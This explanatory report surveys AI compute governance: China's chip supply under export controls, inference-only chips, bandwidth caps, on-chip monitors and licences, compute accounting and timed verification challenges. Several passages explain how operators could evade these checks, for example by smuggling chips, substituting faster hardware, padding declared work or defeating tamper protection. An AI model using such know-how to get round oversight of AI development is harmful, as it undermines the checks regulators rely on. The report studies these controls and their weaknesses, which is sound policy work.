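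Satellite images give an independent check on how much hardware China has. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units on Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia. They estimated from the units' cooling capacity that four buildings can supply 286 megawatts to computers. Assuming the three buildings already running were filled with the chips Huawei was selling at the time, they estimated that these buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the upper end is small compared with Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and only two other sites in China are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

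Individual Chinese chips look better. Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese designer, has published benchmarks in which its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But a company that picks its own metrics can choose ones that favor its chip, and a fast chip helps little without the factories to make it in volume. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reports that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China.

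### Did the rules work?

The best case for the rules compares China's chip supply with what it would have bought without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

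Critics can point out that China still got a great deal of computing power despite the rules. It bought A800s, H800s and H20s legally, rented chips abroad and smuggled others in. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors before sending them to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to a news site's summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100s, that is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in 2026. If all 879,000 chips licensed up to May were H200s and all of them shipped, they could add almost as much as Huawei's production for the year.

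The rules may also have helped Huawei by guaranteeing it customers. When BIS asked for comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train some. It also notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom, so the rules can't be the only cause. Chinese claims about training need care. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

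Even with smuggled chips, China's supply is small beside the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce in 2026. The definitions of AI chips explain only part of this gap, since Nvidia designed around them twice and the government later licensed chips far above their thresholds. The limits on lithography machines and memory have been harder to avoid, because Chinese companies can't get around them by designing a chip with lower performance. They have to replace suppliers that few companies can match. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, but expects its HBM production to grow quickly. In an optimistic scenario for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

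## Proposals to restrict what an AI chip can be used for

Export thresholds limit who can buy a powerful chip, but not what the buyer runs on it. Several proposals would instead let companies and countries own powerful chips, but make the chips poor at training large models or fit them with a device that checks what they do. Training is the usual target because the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) explains that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a state that claims to use its chips only for inference, the running of finished models, needs some way to prove it.

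### Who chooses the computation

The designer of a mining puzzle chooses the computation that every miner must run. A chip maker can run it on different circuits or in a different order, but can't substitute an easier function.

AI developers can choose their own computations, because many different computations can produce a model that performs well. Developers can store numbers with fewer bits, change the model's architecture, exchange data between chips less often, or train a smaller model and run it longer on each question. DeepSeek's engineers reorganized their software to cope with the H800's slow links. A rule based on how training usually works can therefore fail even if nobody designs a new chip.

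Puzzle designers could also respond to custom chips by changing the puzzle, whereas regulators would have to stop developers from changing their methods. Article VIII of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attempt this by restricting research on distributed training, on training with consumer hardware and on the manufacture of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar agreement. It states that its measures would be sufficient today but that new development methods would weaken them.

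### Chips that only run finished models

To train a model, a chip runs it forward on a batch of text, works backward through the layers to find how each parameter should change (backpropagation), and then updates the parameters. Running a finished model needs only the forward part.

Training also needs much more memory than running a model. A model with 70 billion parameters can run in 70 GB if each parameter takes 8 bits. In ordinary training, the chips also store, for each parameter, a gradient (the correction to that parameter) and two running averages of past gradients. With 16-bit parameters and gradients and 32-bit averages, that comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB, plus the intermediate results that backpropagation needs.

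A designer could make a chip poor at training by giving it little memory, slow links to other chips and circuits that run a fixed sequence of operations. The first two only make training more expensive, since a developer can spread the work over more chips. The third could restrict training more, but backpropagation uses the same kind of matrix arithmetic as the forward pass. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered blocking backpropagation on ordinary accelerators. They rated its feasibility low, estimated that it would take 2 to 15 years of work and thought it might be impossible.

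Nvidia's H20 is already better suited to inference, but buyers can make up for its slow arithmetic by using more chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a Princeton paper, explores how selective a built-in limit can be by simulating an Nvidia A100 with a restricted L2 cache, the on-chip memory that all the processing units share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by up to 80% and barely affected the generation of text. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the generation of text instead and barely affected the reading of prompts. The extra circuits are tiny, with fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements.

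The team tested only inference, but training's forward pass closely resembles reading a long prompt, because both involve a lot of arithmetic on large batches. A limit of this sort that hurt training would probably also slow prompt reading, which users of an inference chip need. The design also assumes that nobody can alter the chip.

Commercial inference chips vary in how specialized they are. Scher and Thiergart's examples include Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu. Inferentia has already been adapted for training without great effort, so its presence in a data center is weak evidence that no training happens there. Chips that fix the order of operations in advance may be incapable of useful training. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of chips built to be credibly bad at training as "medium" and estimated that developing them would take one to four years.

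How much an inference chip gains over a GPU depends largely on where it stores the model. Generating text, like Ethash mining, consists mostly of reading from memory, so an inference chip with the same memory stacks as a GPU will probably be only a few times as efficient as the GPU, as custom Ethash machines were. Groq's first chip relies on about 230 MB of fast on-chip memory instead. Custom Zcash miners also outperformed GPUs by using on-chip memory, but a 70 GB model is hundreds of times larger than Zcash's puzzle and needs about 300 Groq chips.

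Unlike a puzzle designer, a regulator would want custom chips to have a large advantage. If inference-only chips were ten times cheaper to run than GPUs, companies that only needed inference would buy them anyway, and a large order for GPUs would stand out. If they were only half as expensive to run, a buyer could plausibly say that the flexibility of GPUs was worth the extra cost.

The rule would bind only customers of manufacturers that follow it. A state with its own chip industry would need only accelerators with enough memory and fast links to train models, and Huawei already makes such accelerators.

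### Why training needs fast links

Limits on the bandwidth between chips have a firmer basis. Developers usually split a training run across groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the text. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which have one entry per parameter, to keep their copies of the model the same. This requires them to move data comparable in size to the whole model every few seconds. A group that runs a finished model sends and receives only text.

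Scher and Thiergart estimated the gap using Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Each group, or pod, has 128 H100s.

1. The model has 405 billion parameters. With 16 bits for each, a gradient takes about 810 GB.
2. A training step takes 6.2 seconds, so a pod must send, and also receive, 131 GB per second.
3. For inference, 16 GPUs read about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a pod reads 40,000.
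4. The model knows 128,000 different tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify one. The pod therefore needs 85 KB per second.

By these figures, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. To allow for better methods, Scher and Thiergart then assumed that pods might exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which would divide the traffic by 10,000.

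| Traffic into or out of a 128-chip pod | Bytes per second |
|---|---|
| Training, with an exchange after every step | 131 GB |
| Training, with rare and compressed exchanges | 13.1 MB |
| Suggested limit (1 megabit per second) | 125 KB |
| Inference | 85 KB |

The suggested limit would still allow inference but make even the improved kind of training about a hundred times slower. Developers could instead give each pod some of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results from pod to pod. Under the limit, this method would process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training run.

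Loading the Llama model into a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart proposed a physical switch that would open a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch's position. Models that produce images or video might not work under the limit.

The estimate also assumes that training consists mostly of updating parameters. Scher and Thiergart warned that developers might eventually use most of their training compute to generate material for the model to learn from, which is inference and needs little bandwidth. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, has moved training in that direction. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore lists twenty ways to govern inference and finds that twelve have a direct or near-direct counterpart in hardware.

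### Training across slow links in 2025 and 2026

The assumption of 10,000-fold savings was a guess based on small experiments, and larger ones have followed. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers could join or leave at any time, each contributing at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, then sent a correction containing only one value in 64, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. This made the correction 146 times smaller than if every value had been sent in 32 bits. Combined with the less frequent exchanges, it cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

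Their model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in an ordinary data center. It did somewhat worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Earlier models trained over the internet, with 10 and 40 billion parameters, had scored 33% and 24% on MMLU. The comparison with Llama 2 isn't controlled, because the two models were trained on different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

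Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a faster method, which lets groups of chips train independently and merges their results in the background without waiting for slow or broken groups. Across distant sites, it ran about as fast as training in one place, while conventional training across those sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the test trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

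DeepMind wanted to make training more reliable. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could continue without the broken chips. Splitting the chips into sixteen independent groups raised this to 86%. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make training tolerate slow links, regardless of what regulators do.

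How well a bandwidth limit works depends on the number chosen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a cap of 1 GB per second outside an approved pod, an idea that came out of a request for comment by the US export office. That is 8 gigabits per second, more than DeepMind's links between regions carried, so the cap would not have slowed DeepMind's run.

Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 megabit per second is 8,000 times lower, and it would still have slowed Covenant's run at least tenfold. Each participant sent about 2 GB per exchange, which would take more than four hours at that speed. Eight H100s would finish the 30 steps between exchanges in under half an hour at the speeds used earlier, and B200s are faster. This doesn't count the time to download other participants' corrections. Covenant had also reached only about a fifth of the data saving that Scher and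 Thiergart allowed for, measured from their baseline of 16-bit gradients.

Covenant used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly an eightieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has publicly shown that these methods work as well at the largest scale. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimated that a run of 10^25 operations over ordinary internet links would cost about three times as much as a centralized one, and judged that bandwidth caps are a weak control and chip tracking is a strong one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes an international system for pausing AI development, also expresses doubt that limits on links will delay training for long.

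A limit in network equipment is at least easy to install. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Ansari rated limits that use external equipment as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative, and did not rate inference-only chips. A state outside the scheme would need its own accelerators, but connecting them would be easier than getting them. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips, three times as many as in each of Scher and Thiergart's pods.

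### Monitors and licences on the chip

Because training methods change, other researchers want a monitor whose rules can change too. In *Part II* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two additions to an accelerator. A guarantee processor observes the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run. A secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. In one promising version, the guarantee processor replaces the component that connects the accelerator to the network, so all data passes through it and its checks don't depend on the accelerator being trustworthy.

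The parties to an agreement could update the rules if enough of them signed the change. This would work somewhat like a hard fork, letting regulators respond to a new training method without replacing the chips. The processor could also support compute accounting, which checks declared workloads against what the chips could have done.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what it has to guarantee. Verifying what a chip has done only requires that tampering leave traces an inspector can find. Restricting future use requires more, because an owner who openly abandons the agreement no longer cares about being caught. In that case, the enclosure must permanently disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the rules.

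Petrie and Aarne compare several ways of adding this to accelerators. Building it into new chips gives the best security, but they estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering for frontier work. Attaching it to existing machines would be faster, but the added parts are easier to separate from the accelerator. New firmware would be fastest but would have to rely on the chip's existing security.

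They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured a flexHEG or tested one against physical attack, and rated the technology as requiring R&D.

Under offline licensing, a simpler mechanism, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid, cryptographically signed licence. Ansari describes a version from the research organization RAND in which an expired licence cuts a GPU to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers unlock by licence, so the idea works commercially. Petrie's more thorough design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop a piece of essential circuitry. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough to protect a block against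 skilled attackers.

Licensing also depends on whoever issues the permits. The issuer could make a mistake, as Nvidia did in 2021 when it signed a driver that lacked the mining limit, but a mistaken permit that expires would do less lasting damage than that driver did.

Location checks require less of the chip. A server sends it a random message, the chip signs the message with a secret key and replies, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the delay includes the trip in both directions. Several dozen servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari cites, and recent Nvidia chips already have most of the necessary security features.

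| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | near-term | the chip's key staying secret |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | requires R&D | the key, and new hardware |
| Licensing and off-switches in hardware | requires R&D | the enclosure or security blocks, and whoever signs |
| FlexHEG | requires R&D | the enclosure, the guarantee processor and correct rules |

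These mechanisms depend on keeping secrets inside a device owned by the party they restrict, not on a computation being hard. Faster or more specialized circuits can't make up for a missing licence, whereas a miner could get around scrypt's memory requirement with a better-designed chip. Current chip security wasn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker, as MIRI notes for location checks.

Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. Against companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than compliance. A state with a specialist laboratory can probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but defeating it on thousands, one at a time, is impractical and leaves evidence for inspectors. The greater danger from a state is a flaw hidden in the design or introduced during manufacture. Such a flaw would affect every chip in a production run, so the security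 of the whole scheme depends on control of the factories.

The ratings reflect one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts. Companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than that work shows. The ratings also leave out what the mechanisms would cost and who would support them. Ansari does consider the politics of remote shutdown, and rates it speculative because many states would refuse chips that a foreign government could switch off.

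### Chips made outside a scheme

A government that objects to a monitor can try to make a chip without one, and the design cost is a minor obstacle. If a modern accelerator cost $1 billion to design, spreading that cost over Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 would add about $670 to each, a few percent of the best model's price.

Fabrication is much harder. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and probably will be for some years. Their proposed system would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building and halt production at any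 factory that inspectors couldn't track.

The argument weakens at its last step. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, consumer graphics cards, how rival governments would check each other's enforcement, and how to respond to a violation. A country that stays outside the agreement can make accelerators openly rather than in a secret factory. Its factories would be easy to find, but stopping them would take diplomacy or force.

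China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory matters a great deal for serving millions of users, but much less for evading a ban on large training runs. Slightly over 1% of Huawei's 2026 output would match 10,000 H100s, which can perform 10^26 operations in 290 days. Huawei's chips would also be unaffected by any limit on links, licence or location check that applied only to Nvidia's.

A smaller country without its own chip industry would have to buy from a maker outside the scheme, smuggle chips or use old ones. Manufacturers had already produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Those chips would lack the new hardware unless somebody retrofitted them.

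The scheme may also come too late. If manufacturers began work on integrated monitors in January 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years would put the changeover between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stop being concentrated enough for governments to require such hardware between 2032 and 2036. Export controls could bring that date forward. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's own chip industry, while loose ones are easy to evade.

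## Checking AI hardware by the work it does

On-chip monitors and licences work only while a secret key stays hidden from the chip's owner. Several researchers have proposed checks that need no such secret. A prover runs the hardware and makes claims about its use, and a verifier uses results, timing and a count of the chips to check whether those claims can be true. Like the designer of a mining puzzle, the verifier has to estimate how fast the other side can do a computation.

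### Compute accounting

The broadest proposal is compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart outline it, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) works it out in detail. The verifier checks that the declared work adds up to nearly everything the declared chips could have done. If it does, those chips had too little capacity left for a large secret training run.

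1. Inspectors count the chips, check their serial numbers against a register and install cameras, so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed.
2. The verifier estimates the chips' capacity by multiplying their number by the hours in the period and by a realistic speed.
3. The prover declares what the chips did. The verifier picks pieces of that work at random and re-runs them on separate machines.
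4. The verifier subtracts the confirmed work from the capacity and examines the remainder.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and declares that they spent 30 days on one training run of 10^25 operations. The chips were available for 7.2 million chip-hours. At full speed an H100 does about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour, but real programs reach only part of that speed, a share known as utilization. Baker and colleagues convert declared work into time like this:

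chip-hours explained = declared operations / (full speed per hour × utilization).

At 40% utilization, the run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours. The remainder is about 260,000 chip-hours, which 360 chips can supply in a month. That gap would be tolerable under an agreement that covers only training runs on thousands of chips.

### Re-running a sample

To check a training run, the verifier starts from a saved copy of the half-trained model, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved copy. For inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of the prompts. If a share f of the declared pieces is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

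1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That number does not depend on how much work the prover declared, so checking takes far less computation than doing the work, as with a mining puzzle.

The formula assumes that the prover cannot change the records after learning which pieces the verifier will check, so the prover first sends a hash of the records, which fixes their contents without revealing them. The formula also assumes that a false piece always fails its re-run. If only half of the false pieces fail, the verifier needs 600 checks for the same confidence.

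The computation needed for checking depends on the length of each piece. If the prover in the example saves the model once an hour, re-running one piece takes 10,000 chip-hours, and re-running 300 takes 3 million, over 40% of the data center's month. If each piece lasts six seconds, about one training step, 300 checks take only 5,000 chip-hours, but the prover must be able to supply the model's state at any step.

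An honest re-run can also give a slightly different answer. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can vary from run to run. For inference, Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random seeds, keeping batches of prompts together and using whole-number arithmetic.

A matching result is not proof that the prover did the work. Baker and colleagues also ask whether anyone could have produced the same records with less computation. Their method assumes, for example, that the prover did not declare the same work twice or pad the code with calculations that the chips never performed. They propose searching for duplicates, comparing intermediate results and inspecting the code. They regard padded code as the hardest of these problems. Requiring the prover to train on data in a random order rules out many fabricated records, but this does not work for reinforcement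 learning when the model generates its own data during training.

The verifier also needs a place to do the re-runs without being able to take the prover's model. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and operates its machines, and the prover guards the building and controls what leaves it.

### Model operations and hardware operations

Compute accounting is only as accurate as its estimate of utilization, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the program and the hardware. Training often reaches about 50%. If the run in the example reached 50% but the verifier assumed 40%, the run needed only 5.6 million chip-hours. The verifier would wrongly attribute another 1.4 million to it, enough for 2.5 × 10^24 undeclared operations.

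Part of the difficulty is that there are two ways to count operations. Model utilization counts only the operations that the training method requires, while hardware utilization counts everything the chip executes, including repeated work. The two differ because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a prover that declares a run of 10^25 operations on chips that performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 may be recomputation, but from the totals alone the verifier cannot rule out a second project half the size of the first.

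Baker and colleagues consider ways to deal with this. The verifier can assume that the prover worked efficiently and treat any shortfall as unexplained, which puts honest but inefficient operators under suspicion. Or the verifier can estimate hardware operations from the chips' power draw and limit how much recomputation the prover may claim. Such a limit is easier to impose on inference, where the two counts normally agree, than on training, where banning recomputation would be expensive. The estimate is difficult in both cases because energy per operation depends on number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature.

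The remaining option is to compare the chips' power draw over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. This works only if no forbidden program can produce a similar pattern without losing too much efficiency. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this is the case, and suggest that a state could tolerate a loss of, say, 20%. They think the method would be stronger if inspectors could briefly read the code while recording a baseline, then monitor only power draw.

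Mining avoids the problem because every attempt at a puzzle takes a fixed amount of work. A verifier who receives 10,000 winning answers of known difficulty can estimate the number of attempts to within about 2%. Scher and Thiergart note that proof of work could already confirm a data center's claim to be mining. They hope researchers can develop something similar for AI, and see re-running as an attempt to do so.

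### Timed challenges

The verifier can also assign the work itself and measure how long the answer takes. This idea comes from software-based attestation, a way to check devices that have no secure hardware. The verifier sends a random number, and the device uses it to calculate a checksum of its own memory. If someone has altered the software, the device must do extra work to produce the checksum of the original software, and the delay reveals the change. The method assumes the device cannot answer faster than expected, because a faster program, a faster processor or help from another machine could hide the delay.

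*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes several checks of this kind. In Memory-printing, the verifier fills a device's spare memory with pseudo-random data, which forces any hidden software into slower flash storage. A SIM card inside the device may time the check, because network delays vary too much to time it remotely. SAGE applies the idea to GPUs. Its checksum program occupies all of the chip's processing units, while a protected part of the host computer's CPU measures how long it takes.

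Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested timed challenges for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it sits in. In one challenge, the GPU multiplies two large matrices, A and B, that the verifier generates from fresh random numbers. The verifier checks the product C with Freivalds' algorithm, which picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For matrices with 40,000 rows and columns, computing C the ordinary way takes 6.4 × 10^13 multiplications and one comparison takes 4.8 × 10^9, about 13,000 times fewer. A wrong product passes one comparison with a probability of at most one half, and passes all five that the tests used with a probability of at most 1 in 32.

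Another challenge is a mining-style puzzle built on Argon2, a memory-hard function. An Nvidia T4 took longer to solve the puzzle while also running a language model, and a 9 GB model caused more delay than a 2 GB one. But solving times are random, with a standard deviation as large as the average, so the verifier needs about 400 answers to detect a 10% slowdown reliably. A chain of squarings, in which each step needs the result of the one before, gave much steadier times.

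Monfared and colleagues also designed a memory test. The verifier loads a large block of random data into the GPU's memory and, at an unpredictable moment, requests a hash that depends on all of it. If the prover has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it back over a slower connection. An H100 can read 80 GB from its own memory in 24 milliseconds, but needs 1.25 seconds to receive that much from the rest of its server. Fetching it from another H100 over a fast link takes only 0.18 seconds, so the verifier also has to rule out help from neighbouring chips.

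Monfared and colleagues present these tests as indicators of use, not proofs. Continuous testing takes up computing power and electricity that the prover could use for permitted work. A one-minute test each day takes 0.07% of a chip's time but gives no evidence about the other 1,439 minutes. Short tests are therefore better at confirming that a chip exists and runs at its declared speed than at showing what it was used for.

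### Chips faster than declared

Suppose the verifier keeps all the declared chips busy with challenges, and the prover secretly has a chip that answers k times faster. If 1/k of the counted chips are of this kind, they can answer every challenge, and the rest are free. The free share is

1 − 1/k.

The table applies this to a data center with 10,000 declared H100s. The last column shows how long the free chips would take to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take all 10,000 chips about 290 days.

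| k | Similar advantage in mining, per joule | Chips answering challenges | Chips left free | Days for a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Ethash, first custom machine | 6,667 | 3,333 (33%) | 870 |
| 4 | Ethash, best custom machine | 2,500 | 7,500 (75%) | 390 |
| 1,000 | Bitcoin's SHA-256, roughly | 10 | 9,990 (99.9%) | 290 |

The comparison with mining uses energy because inspectors can meter a data center's power. If a substitute chip is not allowed to draw more power than the chip it replaces, its advantage in work per joule limits how much faster it can answer.

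A k of 1.5 was an excellent result for a mining puzzle, and Ethereum's graphics-card miners could tolerate it. In a data center, the same advantage would free a third of the capacity for undeclared work, or more than 33,000 of 100,000 declared chips. Whether a k of 1.5 is good enough for a verifier depends on how much undeclared capacity would be dangerous.

A challenge based on plain hashing would therefore be useless. The Argon2 puzzle that Monfared and colleagues ran used 1 MB of memory per thread, which they expected to make custom chips inefficient. But Monero's CryptoNight used 2 MiB, and custom chips still gained a 44-fold to 88-fold advantage over graphics cards. Argon2 is a different function, so custom chips may not gain as much, but a 44-fold advantage would leave 98% of the chips free.

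RandomX limited custom chips to a two- to fivefold advantage over CPUs, but AI accelerators run such programs poorly, so the ordinary processors in the same server might answer a challenge faster. To keep k small, the verifier needs a task for which the declared chip is already close to the best available. Ethash-style memory reading suits AI accelerators because they already use the fastest memory on the market. Matrix multiplication also suits them because they are custom chips built for it. If k is 1.1 to 1.2, as ProgPoW's designers estimated, such a challenge would free only 9% to 17% of the chips.

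For both memory-reading and matrix-multiplication challenges, a newer accelerator is the more likely threat. An H100 does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as an A100 and reads its memory 1.7 times as fast. If a prover declared A100s but had H100s, arithmetic challenges would leave 69% of the H100s' capacity free, and memory challenges would leave 40% free. A verifier would also have to update the expected speeds as programmers found faster methods, as they did within weeks for Equihash.

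The formula covers only substitutes among the counted chips. If a machine elsewhere answered the challenges, all the declared chips would be free.

### Inspectors and network taps

Most proposals therefore add physical checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven, tamper-proof cameras in five, monitoring devices outside the chips in four and re-running of declared work in three. Inspectors can check whether chips match the declared model by comparing a sample with known reference chips or taking a few apart, which reduces the uncertainty about k.

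*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes adding network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, to every link into and out of a group of a few hundred accelerators. The taps send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the prover keeps the data. The verifier then picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an auditing room inside the data center. Computers in that room repeat the declared work and report whether the results match. A chip outside the group could not help answer a challenge without sending traffic through a tap.

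Under the proposal, neither the prover nor the verifier has to trust the other's electronics. The auditing room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no result would leave until their outputs match. Both sides must trust some shared parts, but these are simple optical ones that both can inspect, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal. Chips are harder to check, because researchers have altered them in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

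The author also suggests wiping memory before or between jobs. The verifier fills every chip's memory with random data and spot-checks it, so that no hidden model can remain. Wiping would take tens of minutes for a group of accelerators, and hours if it included the servers' solid-state drives. The method assumes that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's, which nobody has yet demonstrated over a data center network.

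The design assumes that every connection, including radio, is tapped and that guards and inspectors notice any changes to the cabling. The author aims for a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate monitoring may need a sensor or tap for almost every data-center AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

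Physical checks work only on chips that inspectors know exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If inspectors doubt what the chips at a known data center are doing, they can have the power cut off as a last resort.

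### Proof of useful work

If AI chips could mine cryptocurrency while doing their ordinary work, the winning answers would also be evidence of that work. Researchers have wanted a puzzle whose computation is useful in itself since 1992, when Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email senders solve puzzles to discourage spam. A 2017 attempt at a useful proof of work required so much extra computation that its designers withdrew the claim that it was useful.

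*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) proposes a puzzle based on matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI. The miner starts with two matrices, A and B, whose product they need.

1. The miner hashes A and B together with a fresh random seed, and uses the result to generate two "noise" matrices, E and F.
2. The miner multiplies A + E by B + F in small square blocks.
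3. The miner hashes the intermediate results. A hash below the target wins.
4. The miner removes the noise to get the product AB.

The noise stops a miner from choosing matrices that are easy to multiply, such as ones full of zeros. But removing it must also take little computation. With completely random noise, an honest miner would need three full multiplications to get AB, while a miner who did not care about AB would need only one. Komargodski and colleagues build each noise matrix from two thin strips of numbers so that it is quick to multiply. For matrices of 40,000 rows and strips 128 numbers wide, adding and removing the noise takes about 2% extra computation.

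That creates a new weakness, because a miner who chose zeros would only have to multiply E by F, which is now easy. Hashing the intermediate results deals with this, since the miner must then calculate every step of the multiplication, not just the final answer. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that no shortcut produces all the steps, but they have not proved it.

A custom chip for this puzzle would have to multiply matrices better than an AI accelerator, and several of the world's richest companies are already trying to build such a chip. That should keep k small, provided that the puzzle also uses the rest of the accelerator. Pearl, a live blockchain that uses the puzzle, may not meet that condition. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, found that mining on Pearl kept a GPU's arithmetic circuits 95% to 100% busy but used less than 30% of its memory bandwidth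 and under 4 GB of memory. A specialized chip could perhaps leave out most of the expensive memory that AI work needs, though nobody appears to have built one.

Pearl's check confirms that a miner multiplied two matrices correctly, but not that anyone needed the answer. As with training methods, the party being checked chooses the computation. Basu submitted 44 answers based on random matrices, and a mining pool accepted them all. Pearl's own reference program also generates its matrices at random. Basu searched the text inside the most widely used mining program and found thousands of terms related to the puzzle but none related to running AI models.

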